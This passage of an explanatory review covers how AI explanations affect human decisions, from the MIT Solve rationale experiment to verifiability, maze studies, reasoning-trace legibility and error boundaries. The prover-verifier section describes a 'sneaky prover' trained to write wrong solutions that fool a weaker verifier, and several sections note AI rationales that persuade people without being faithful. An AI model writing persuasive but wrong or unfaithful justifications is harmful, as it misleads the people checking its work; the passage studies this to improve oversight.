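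*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues), the 2024 version of the study, describes how evaluators screened 48 submissions and decided which were good enough to advance to the next round. They used a standard list of criteria, some objective and some subjective. Of the 228 evaluators, 72 were experts, meaning people affiliated with MIT Solve as staff, sponsors or reviewers, and 156 were volunteers from a wider community. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each submission, and when it recommended failing one, it named the criteria the submission had missed.

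Evaluators in the experiment worked under three conditions. They had no AI in the first, saw GPT-4's recommendation in the black-box condition, and saw the same recommendation with a written rationale in the "narrative" condition. Lane and colleagues randomly assigned each evaluator to two of the three conditions and gave them a random selection of submissions, which produced 3,002 screening decisions.

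Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission than those without it. When GPT-4 recommended a pass, or a failure on objective grounds, evaluators followed the recommendation equally often with or without a rationale. On subjective criteria, they followed its recommendations 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. Experts and volunteers responded in much the same way.

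To judge quality, the researchers asked experts to assess the submissions in depth. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluators who saw AI recommendations, with or without rationales, made better decisions than those without AI. Those who saw rationales complied more, but their decisions were no better than those of evaluators who saw only the recommendation. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version of the paper as finding that black-box recommendations improve decision quality "whereas narrative explanations do not". The two versions differ on whether evaluators with a rationale do better than those with no AI, but in both, adding the rationale raised compliance without raising quality.

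The clearest evidence that an AI's reasons persuade people comes from strong venture submissions that GPT-4 wrongly advised rejecting. In ESSEC Knowledge's podcast interview *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, co-author Charles Ayoubi says that evaluators overrode this advice about 80% of the time when they saw only the recommendation, and about 40% of the time when they also saw a rationale.

Overall quality didn't fall accordingly, probably because the rationales also led people to reject more of the weak submissions. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology firm's summary of the newer version, reports that rationales led evaluators to let through fewer weak ventures but turn away more strong ones. It also reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time in both AI conditions, compared with 54% among those who never saw its advice. If these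 figures are right, the rationales had little effect on how often people followed the AI overall and mainly affected rejections.

Whether this trade is acceptable depends on how much harm each error does. In a first screening round, a weak venture that gets through will face another round of judges, while a strong one that evaluators reject is out of the competition. An inspector looking for fraud might want the opposite bias, because checking an honest claim a second time does little harm.

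One result from the 2024 version suggests that evaluators were assessing the AI's recommendations. Lane and colleagues recorded mouse movements and found that evaluators who engaged more with a recommendation to fail an application on objective grounds, as measured by their clicks, were more likely to override it, especially when they had a rationale. Evaluators can check a statement such as "the team has no prototype" against the application, but they have much less to check when the verdict is that an idea lacks originality. However, the study did not randomly assign how much evaluators engaged, and those who already doubted the AI may have clicked more because they were looking for grounds to disagree.

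The experiment covers one kind of task, in which evaluators had little time and many submissions to read. It measures quality by the opinions of other experts (four, according to Okoone), not by how the ventures later fared. An unconventional venture might look weak to those experts too. The rationales came from GPT-4, which is several generations old. A current model would probably make fewer wrong rejections, but it might also write more convincing reasons for the ones it did make.

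### Why reasons persuade

A common account of how people respond to AI explanations draws on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast mode that uses shortcuts and a slow, effortful one. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) applies this theory to AI advice. On this account, people mostly use the fast mode, so they rarely work through an explanation and can take its presence or polish as a sign that the AI is competent. By 2021, several experiments had found that people given wrong AI advice with an explanation still made worse decisions, on average, than people with no AI.

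Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), looked for both evaluation and persuasion in the same group of people. In an online experiment, 200 participants sorted items into price classes with an AI's help, and some also saw how each item's features had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers counted how often participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and how often from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. They also asked participants how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how much responsibility it had for the decision.

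Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which had opposing effects. Other things being equal, participants who found the AI transparent were less likely to adopt its wrong answers, which is consistent with them evaluating its answers. But they also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and people with these attitudes adopted more wrong answers. Someone who holds the AI responsible for a decision has less reason to check it, even if they don't think the AI is especially good.

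No comparable effects appeared when the AI's answers were right. This counts against a simple account of persuasion, under which explanations should also lead people to accept more good advice. Another weakness of the analysis is that the experimenters controlled only the explanations. Participants rated their own trust and responsibility, and a third factor, such as a lack of interest in the task, could have produced both high trust and careless acceptance.

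Researchers can isolate persuasion more cleanly with a placebo explanation, which looks like a reason but carries no useful information about the case. If people follow the advice more often when they see one, evaluation can't be the cause. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) lists placebo explanations among cases where explanations failed to help or did harm. The paper focuses on a newer practice, using a language model to turn the numerical output of an explanation method into plain prose. Such prose scores well for plausibility and coherence, but the paper concludes that people use it as a reason to trust the AI and that it doesn't help them decide. High ratings are poor evidence of usefulness, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer would earn them too.

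### Wrong explanations and people's own suspicions

When an AI's explanation is wrong, its form affects how much it misleads people. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of how people judge tutors' feedback with AI help, summarises earlier experiments in which misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than errors in text. Wrong visual and written explanations were doubly misleading together, but when the two conflicted, people were more likely to question the AI. This may be another case of double counting, in which people take two explanations that agree as separate pieces of evidence, although both may come from the same mistake.

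The same summary also reports that causal explanations, which give the cause behind an answer, helped people recognise that the AI was unreliable when it was wrong. People can check a claim about causes against their own knowledge of how the world works, whereas a highlighted word shows that the model gave it weight but not why.

People's own knowledge can also mislead them. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues in which explanations highlighted either words related to gender or words relevant to the task. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when they saw gendered words, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others. The suspicion was reasonable, since a model that relies on gender may well be unfair, but people can't tell from a dubious cue alone whether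 the model's answer in a particular case is wrong, or in which direction to correct it.

Expertise should make evaluation easier, and a recent experiment in *Nature Medicine*, reported by DHInsights (2026), partly supports this. Primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed images of skin lesions. Explanations written by a language model didn't make participants more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did, but they made the physicians' confidence better match whether they were right. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026), an MIT account of research on diagnosing skin cancer, reports that non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors.

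Doctors' confidence is more useful when it better matches their accuracy, even if the accuracy itself stays the same. A physician who is unsure about the cases they are likely to get wrong can refer those patients to a dermatologist or order a biopsy. An experiment that scores only the first diagnosis would not measure this benefit.

In the MIT Solve experiment, by contrast, experts were as easily swayed as volunteers. This may be because the experts were people connected with the competition, who did not necessarily know more than the volunteers about a given health technology. It may also be because the rationales affected judgments on subjective criteria, where even a specialist has few facts to weigh against a well-written opinion.

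### What reasons could add

These disappointing averages measure how much explanations helped people, which may be much less than they could have helped. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) separates three quantities. The theoretic value of an explanation is the most it could improve performance on the task. Its human-complementary value is the relevant information it could add to what people's judgements already contain. Its behavioural value is the change it produces in real decisions. Better presentation or more user training may help when an explanation has high theoretic value and no behavioural value, but neither can help when it has no theoretic value.

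In theory, an AI's reasons can be very valuable. In the earlier example of a rare disease, the doctor can't tell from the AI's flag alone whether it rests on separate evidence or only on what the doctor has already seen. A truthful list of the evidence behind the flag would show which, and could prevent an unnecessary treatment.

People don't seem to seek out explanations, even when explanations could help them. Harvard's D^3 Institute describes a study by Alex Chan of lending decisions, in which explanations could help participants combine their own knowledge with an algorithm's prediction. Participants valued explanations 23.7% more, but only after explicit guidance through the logic of combining the two. Explanations could also reveal that a prediction discriminated against a group of borrowers, and people tended to avoid them when their incentives conflicted with fairness.

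People are more likely to engage with an AI's reasons when checking them is easier than doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the reading, and people accepted the AI's answer.

Explanations also have uses that accuracy scores don't measure. If an explanation shows that a model relies partly on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, a developer can fix the model before doctors use it. A person refused a loan may want an explanation to learn what to change before applying again, a use that researchers call recourse. That explanation must identify the factors that actually led to the refusal, including at least some that the applicant can control, whether or not it helped the loan officer decide.

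Officials and professionals often have to justify their decisions, sometimes by law. A stated reason gives the person affected something to contest, which a bare score does not. If a charity tells an applicant that it rejected the proposal for lack of a prototype, the applicant can send a photograph of one. This works even if the evaluator never questioned the reason, as long as someone at the charity will reconsider.

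A language model's rationale does not necessarily describe how the model reached its recommendation, so it is less useful for explaining a decision to an applicant than it appears. An evaluator who copies the rationale into a rejection letter may give the applicant a reason that played no part in the recommendation and that no one has checked. The applicant could then answer that reason fully without addressing whatever led the AI to recommend rejection.

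## When a person can check the recommendation

The MIT Solve evaluators could check a claim that a team had no prototype, but a claim that an idea lacked originality gave them little to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) builds a general theory on this difference, arguing that explanations help people outperform an AI only to the extent that they let people verify its answers.

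### Why verification matters

To make better decisions than an AI, a person has to override it mostly when it is wrong. The AI's overall track record doesn't show which recommendations are wrong, so the person needs evidence about the case at hand.

An explanation could supply that evidence, but most explanations describe the model's behaviour instead. A loan officer might learn that income counted for twice as much as age in a prediction, but that doesn't show whether the prediction is right. A model can also reach a wrong answer for credible reasons, or a right answer for bad reasons that may lead a person to reject it. Even a person who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem themselves, so the explanation saves them no time.

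Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. In 24, it did not. In 21 of those, people with the AI did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In the other three they did, but they also did so without the explanations. In the remaining five results, people could verify the answer, and people with the AI outperformed both.

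The perfect fit is partly a reason for caution, because Fok and Weld decided what counted as verifiable after the results were known, and some of their decisions are debatable. For multiple-choice questions about long texts, for example, they counted a fixed written rationale as unverifiable and an interactive one as verifiable. The five successes also involve tasks with definite answers, such as trivia questions and mazes, so the kind of task may matter as much as the explanation.

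Research on human groups also supports the theory. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin and colleagues found that a group can solve a mathematical problem if just one member has the right answer and can demonstrate it to the others. The others must know enough to recognise a right answer, and the member who has it needs the time and ability to show them. On matters of judgement, where nobody can demonstrate an answer, groups have to settle for consensus.

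If an explanation only needs to help a person verify an answer, it doesn't have to describe how the model reached that answer. A language model might guess an answer and then write a sound argument for it, which a reader could still check. Fok and Weld limit this claim to single decisions. They accept that faithful explanations, which describe the model's reasoning, help developers find faults and may help users learn what an AI can do.

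### A maze route and a loan

Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out and highlights a route. Finding a route may mean trying many dead ends, but checking one only means following it and looking for walls. A person can accept the routes that work and search for their own when one fails. They can gain from this even if the AI is usually wrong. If the AI is right on a share *a* of cases, the person is right on a share *h* alone, and checking is perfect, the two together score

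*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*.

Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that is right only 10% of the time. With its help, a person who scores 80% alone would score 82%, and one who scores 50% alone would score 55%.

Even in a maze, a person can't check every answer by looking at a route. If the route crosses a wall, the person knows that it is wrong but not whether the maze has a way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid route to one of them doesn't show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld suggest showing the shortest route to each exit. The person could then compare the lengths, but would still have to trust that each route was the shortest one to its exit.

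A recommendation about a loan is harder to check. Suppose an AI predicts that an applicant will repay, citing a steady income and low debts. The loan officer can confirm both facts, but people with steady incomes and low debts sometimes default. The bank can find out whether the prediction was right only by making the loan and waiting to see whether the applicant repays.

Checking can still expose a recommendation that rests on a plain mistake. If the AI cites a salary that the applicant no longer earns, the officer has a good reason to reconsider. Fok and Weld give a medical example, in which an AI justifies a lung cancer diagnosis by highlighting something outside the lung. However, such checks can't confirm that a sensible-looking recommendation is right.

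Loan decisions also show a problem with the usual definition of overreliance, which is following advice that turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details and identical AI advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By this definition, an officer who followed the advice both times relied on it appropriately once and overrelied on it once, even though the two cases looked the same when the officer decided.

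They propose judging the officer's strategy instead. By this standard, following the AI is appropriate whenever it can be expected to do better than the officer, given what the officer knows at the time. The standard is fairer to the officer but harder to apply, because a researcher has to estimate how well the officer and the AI would each do on cases of that kind. One way to do this is to use Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker, who makes the best use of the available information.

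### What checking costs

People don't always check what they could. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, explain this as a choice, which need not be conscious, between the effort of checking and its benefits. They state the account in words, but a simple version fits in an inequality. Let *w* be the chance that the AI is wrong, as the person sees it, *g* what the person gains by catching an error, and *e* the effort of checking, in the same units. Checking is worthwhile when

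*wg* > *e*.

Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five and catching an error is worth 50 cents, so checking gains 10 cents on average. If solving a large maze feels like 30 cents' worth of effort, a person who sees only the AI's answer will accept it without checking. If the AI also highlights its route, and following the route feels like 4 cents' worth of effort, the person will check. On a small maze that takes 2 cents' worth of effort to solve, they will check with or without the route, so highlighting it makes little difference.

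The inequality also suggests that people will check less as AI improves. If the AI in this example were wrong only one time in a hundred, checking would gain the person half a cent on average, too little to justify even following the route. A person may also gain less from catching an error than others do. A clerk who processes claims does the work of checking each one, but the claimant suffers most of the harm from a mistake.

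Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The mazes were small (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) or large (50 × 50). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Whenever it was wrong, its route crossed a wall. Participants practised with feedback, then did the task without feedback.

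| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether the AI's route was highlighted | The route reduced overreliance on large mazes, but had no clear effect on small or medium ones |
| 2 | 340, half from study 1 | Highlighted route or written directions | Less overreliance with the highlighted route, on medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286, of whom 31 were new | How visible the AI's error was | Overreliance fell to zero when the route changed colour after crossing a wall |
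| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up for an explanation | They gave up more on medium mazes than on small ones, and more for a highlighted route than for written directions |

In the first study, participants who saw no route overrelied more on medium mazes than on small ones, as the account predicts if larger mazes take more effort to check. On large mazes, seeing the route also made participants' answers more accurate. The written directions in the second study listed every step ("left, up, right"), so they contained the same information as the highlighted route. But participants had to trace them through the maze one word at a time, and they overrelied about as much as people who saw no explanation.

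The fifth study measured how much participants valued the explanations. Participants chose repeatedly between a maze that paid 100 credits and came with only the AI's answer, and a maze that paid less but came with an explanation. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find where the two options seemed equally good. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for the explanation on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

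The result for the route that changed colour is the least certain, because only 15 people saw it. It is also a special case, since the change of colour showed them the AI's mistake. A real system that could detect its own mistake would do better to correct it than to signal it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations saved people little effort, since people could easily judge whether a review was positive without help, and the written arguments for law-school questions were hard to follow. This is plausible, but every wrong answer in the maze studies also had a visible flaw. GPT-4's argument against a strong venture might contain no flaw that an evaluator could find, however hard they looked. The maze studies show that making checking easier reduces overreliance when a check can settle whether the recommendation is right, but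 they don't show what happens when it can't.

### Sound advice with no short justification

Some good recommendations have no short justification, so a better explanation can't always make them easy to check. One valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but one line of play proves much less about a chess move, because the opponent chooses half the moves. The published line for AlphaZero's queen move to c1 shows what happens if Black plays those particular replies. To prove that the move is best, White would need a good answer to every other reply, and then to every reply after that.

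If Black has 30 possible replies at each turn and White needs just one good answer to each, a complete justification covers 27,000 lines after three replies and 24.3 million after five. Some moves require far fewer lines, such as a series of checks that leaves Black only one or two replies each time. A quiet move that improves White's position for the next twenty moves doesn't limit Black's replies in this way.

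*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) supports this point with complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. Mazes belong to a class of problems called NP, in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. For a maze, the proof is the route. Computer scientists believe that working out who wins a game is, in general, outside NP. If they are right, some winning positions have no proof that a computer can check quickly.

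A particular chess move may still have a short explanation, because the theory covers games of every size, while chess has a fixed board, and it concerns the hardest positions rather than typical ones. Partial explanations can also be useful. A coach can say that a move brings a badly placed piece back into play, and a student can test the reply that worries them most and see how the engine answers it. But this leaves most of the possible continuations unexplored, so the student still has to take the engine's overall judgement on trust.

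### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a computer can do the checking. A proof assistant is a program that tests each step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic. A mathematician who relies on one has to trust the program and confirm that the formal statement means what it should, but doesn't have to read the proof. The mathematician's effort in verifying a proof therefore hardly depends on its length.

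Such a check shows that a result is correct without helping anyone understand it. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, mention the 2026 disproof of the unit distance conjecture among the long-standing mathematical problems that AI has solved. The conjecture proposed a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. If a proof assistant accepts a formal version of the disproof, a reader can be sure that the conjecture is false without knowing why it is false or where else the idea behind the disproof could be used. To learn those things, the reader needs an explanation written for people. Nine mathematicians, including Noga Alon and Timothy Gowers, published a paper of remarks on the disproof.

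Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, draw the same distinction for language models. They call an answer legible if a person can tell from it whether the solution is correct, regardless of how the model found it. An explanation, in their sense, describes the model's reasoning, whether or not that reasoning is correct, so a person can have either without the other. An engineer who uses a machine-checked result makes a better decision now but doesn't get better at judging the next result alone.

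### Training a model to be checkable

Most advice doesn't come as a formal proof. Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tried to train a language model to write ordinary solutions that people could check. They used grade-school word problems with known answers and set up a game between two models. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier, a much weaker model, scores how likely each one is to be right. The verifier stands in for a person who is less capable than the AI.

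The prover plays two roles, which the researchers assign at random. As the helpful prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the sneaky prover, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. Training then proceeds in rounds:

1. The researchers train the verifier on a mixture of right and wrong solutions, so that it learns to score the right ones higher.
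2. They train the prover against this verifier in both roles, until the sneaky prover finds wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training material and start the next round with a fresh copy of each model.

The sneaky prover is there to stop the verifier from relying on superficial signs of quality, such as a confident tone. Ideally, the helpful prover's solutions are all correct and the verifier accepts all of them (completeness), and no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept a wrong one (soundness). The researchers aimed only to approach this ideal.

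In an example OpenAI published, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover set the problem up correctly but wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and got 75 for her father's age. Its arithmetic was correct, so someone who checked only the arithmetic would have missed the error.

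The researchers gave paid contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. For comparison, they trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimised ones. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round, and ended up judging them about as well as the original model's. The sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to judge, though the researchers warn that this test had design flaws.

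The legible model was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness. OpenAI reports that it improved about half as much. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the scores as roughly 60% for the legible model and 80% for the other. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. Whether it is worth accepting depends on how people use the answers. Someone who will accept every answer without reading it should prefer the more accurate model, but someone who will check each answer and can solve the problems the model gets wrong may do better with the legible one.

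The experiment used easy problems from a single dataset. The method needs known answers to train on, and problems whose answers people can justify in words. Kirchner and colleagues point out, for example, that people recognise faces easily but can hardly explain how. The contractors only judged finished solutions and didn't make their own decisions with the model's help, so the test measured how well they could check solutions but not how much checking would help them.

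Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the loss of accuracy came from using one text both to find the answer and to justify it. Kim and Lee split these tasks between two models. They trained a solver only to find right answers and a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a weaker model could check. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time and scored 56.9%, against 57.0% for the solver alone. A single model trained in roughly the older way scored 22.3%, but Kim and Lee note that it had no room to reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of its poor score. The models were small, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

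A translator might write a persuasive case for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee tried to prevent this by rewarding it for convincing the verifier when the solver was right and penalising it for doing so when the solver was wrong. The translation still doesn't describe how the solver found its answer. By Fok and Weld's standard, this is acceptable as long as the reader can check the answer.

### What reasoning models write

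Kirchner and colleagues found that training only for correct answers made solutions harder to read, and this kind of training has since become central to the field. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought, or trace, before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts many problems and earns a reward when its final answer is right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that such training favours traces that help produce correct answers but doesn't require those traces to be valid derivations.

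People have found some of these traces hard to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed 100 people five questions each, with answers and one of four kinds of reasoning. Participants rated how well they understood the reasoning on a five-point scale. Traces from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored 3.46, while summaries of the same traces scored 4.55. Participants also found the raw traces much more mentally demanding and frustrating. Yet when the researchers trained four smaller models on each kind of reasoning, the raw traces led to the highest accuracy for three of the four.

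Those ratings measure what people found clear, not whether they could spot a mistake. A summary that leaves out the doubtful steps might be easier to follow and harder to check. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used a more practical test, though with weaker models as readers instead of people. They gave the weaker models a growing portion of each of 84,396 traces from 12 open models and recorded how often the weaker models could finish the problem.

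More accurate models tended to write slightly less useful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate of the 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first, so a capable model can write traces that others can use. Kimi-K2-Thinking's traces were also long and repetitive, which may matter little to a model but would slow a person down.

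The training objective also seems to affect how easy a model's reasoning is to read. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) compares versions of a model trained for different goals, using another language model to score their reasoning for readability. Training only for correctness lowered the score by 2.1 points, while training only for faithful reasoning raised it by 1.5.

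Sullivan and Koller, writing in October 2026, tried to explain why models' reasoning drifts away from ordinary language. They describe traces from frontier models that break down into fragments such as "Ear illusions". They also cite a 2025 study by Jose, in which removing the illegible parts of a trace made the model's answers considerably worse, so the model was apparently still using text that people couldn't read.

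They define language drift as the average, over prompts *x*, of

Σ *P*(*t* | *x*) ln [*P*(*t* | *x*) / *π*(*t* | *x*)],

where *t* is a piece of reasoning together with its answer, *P* is the probability that a person would write it, and *π* the probability that the model would. The sum is zero when the model writes exactly as people do, and grows as the model becomes less likely to write what people would. Sullivan and Koller prove that training on a fixed set of written examples puts a ceiling on drift, whereas rewarding only the final answer puts none. They also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn, and conclude that readable reasoning can't be preserved without some loss of performance.

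The proof doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the definition of drift counts the answers as well as the reasoning. Suppose a question has two possible answers and people choose the right one half the time. A model that writes the same reasoning as people but gives the right answer 99% of the time has a drift of about 1.6. At 99.9% its drift is 2.8, and it keeps rising as accuracy approaches 100%, even though the reasoning is still in ordinary English. Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model attaches right answers to reasoning that leads people to wrong ones, the words must have changed their meaning. Even if they are right, this doesn't show that the text has to become unreadable, or how much performance a readable model would lose.

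Sullivan and Koller's experiments show drift under narrower conditions. They trained three small models on grade-school mathematics, then had other models predict each answer from part of the reasoning. For two of the models, reasoning trained by reward was harder to follow than reasoning trained on written examples. The third could already solve many of the problems before training, and its reasoning showed almost no such difference. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift arises when a model has to find new ways to solve problems, which is also when people would most want to read its reasoning.

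Most people who ask a commercial chatbot for advice don't see its raw reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues left out proprietary models such as GPT-5 because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning traces. A summary can still help a person check a recommendation if it points to something outside the model, such as a clause in a contract or a calculation the person can repeat. A summary that only restates the reasoning more clearly is easier to read but gives the person no more evidence that the answer is right.

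## Knowing where the AI is likely to be wrong

People who can neither follow an AI's reasons nor check its answers can still use its advice well if they know where it tends to fail. For example, a radiologist might learn that a system often misreads scans of patients with metal implants. The radiologist can then read those scans without the system and rely on it for the rest.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls the pattern of an AI's failures its error boundary. People can build a mental model of this boundary only from the features of a case that they can see.

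### How people learn where an AI fails

Bansal and colleagues used a game to study this kind of learning by itself. Online workers watched objects of different shapes, colours and sizes pass along an assembly line, and an AI named Marvin labelled each one as defective or not. The true labels were random, so workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves. They could accept Marvin's label, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button, which always produced the right label but earned nothing. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right, and workers had only the feedback after each round to learn when that was.

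One worker's choices show how a mental model forms. Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles but still accepted its labels for small blue ones. The worker stopped doing this after further losses, but then accepted a wrong label for another small red circle. After that, the worker apparently realised that colour didn't matter and made no more mistakes. A mental model that is too narrow, as this worker's was at first, leads to overreliance, while one that is too broad, such as distrusting Marvin on all small objects, leads to underreliance.

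Workers earned more when a single rule described Marvin's errors, such as "red and square", than when there were two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They earned less when the objects had more visible features, because more features make more rules possible. For a given number of features, they earned more when a single rule had more conditions, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors becoming more specific.

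Random errors were the hardest to learn. When Marvin was always right outside the rule and wrong 70% or 85% of the time inside it, workers improved with practice. When Marvin was also wrong 15% of the time outside the rule, only about half of the workers chose the better action, and this hardly changed over the game. The payments may partly explain this, because with those extra errors, accepting Marvin's label outside the rule earned only 1 cent on average, which gave workers little reward from which to learn that accepting was right.

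Errors can also look random because the person and the AI have different information. If a system fails whenever a blood test is out of date, a doctor whose screen doesn't show the test's date will see no pattern in the failures.

The game probably makes this learning look easier than it is. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each condition and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless workers. This may also have removed people who tried to learn the pattern and failed. Workers also got feedback immediately, unlike loan officers or judges.

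People who know where an AI fails can sometimes prevent the failure. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a report on a research programme in explainable AI, describes a combat game in which the researchers planted faults in the AI. One AI stopped attacking when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could draw the enemy out of that corner before switching the AI on. The report concludes that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better partner than a more capable one.

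### When an update moves the errors

Mental models go out of date when developers update the AI. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these mistakes and follows the wrong advice.

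Suppose the doctor in this example sees 1,000 patients and the old version is wrong about 50, all of them younger. The doctor accepts its advice on elderly patients, reviews its advice on younger ones, catches 40 of the 50 errors and never overrides correct advice. Doctor and AI together are then right about 990 patients. The new version is wrong about only 20 patients, but all of them are elderly, so the doctor catches none of these errors and the two together are right about only 980.

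Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves what worked with a compatibility score:

*C* = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right).

Here the new version is correct on 930 of the 950 cases the old one got right, so *C* is 97.9%. If the new version's 20 errors had all been among the old version's 50, *C* would be 100%, and a doctor who still caught four errors in five would be right about 996 patients.

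| Version | AI alone | Compatibility | Doctor and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 95.0% | – | 99.0% |
| New, with errors on elderly patients | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| New, with errors only where the old version failed | 98.0% | 100% | 99.6% |

A compatibility score of 97.9% is the lowest possible for two versions with these accuracies, because the new version makes only 20 errors in total. The doctor is mainly affected by which cases the new errors fall on, so Bansal and colleagues also define a local form of compatibility, under which an update may not introduce errors on cases where the user trusts the AI. The score counts all cases because a developer with thousands of users rarely knows when each of them trusts the AI.

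They tested the effect of updates in the assembly-line game. Halfway through 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the new errors were a subset of the old ones, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. These workers did better than workers whose AI had not changed. For others, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin had labelled correctly before, and these workers did worse than those with the older, less accurate AI. Their performance stabilised once they had learned the new pattern, but users may not have time to do this if a developer releases updates often.

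Ordinary training does not prevent an updated model from making new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, using 200 examples for the first model and 5,000 for the second. The second model always performed better overall, but compatibility, the share of the first model's correct predictions that the second also got right, ranged from only 40% to 76%. Updates that add less data might cause fewer new errors.

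A developer can reduce new errors by penalising them during training. If *p* is the probability that the new model gives to the right answer, the usual training loss for an example is −ln *p*. Bansal and colleagues change this to

−(1 + *λc*) ln *p*,

where *c* is 1 if the old model got the example right and 0 if it didn't, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. For example, if the new model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2, the usual loss is 1.61. With *λ* = 2, the loss is still 1.61 if the old model was wrong too, but rises to 4.83 if the old model was right. In their tests, this raised compatibility at first with little loss of performance, but pushing compatibility higher made the model less accurate.

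A developer could also tell users what has changed in each update. Bansal and colleagues point out that this takes up users' time, and that an update may change the model in too many ways to summarise.

### Errors like a person's own

People might find an AI's errors easier to anticipate if they resemble their own, but such an AI has less to add. In the earlier example, where the person is right on 70 of 100 cases and the AI on 80, the overlap between their errors sets the best and worst scores they can reach together, if the person always keeps an answer that the AI shares:

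| Where the AI's 20 errors fall | Best possible score | Worst possible score |
|---|---|---|
| All on cases the person gets wrong | 80 | 70 |
| Independently of the person's errors | 94 | 56 |
| All on cases the person gets right | 100 | 50 |

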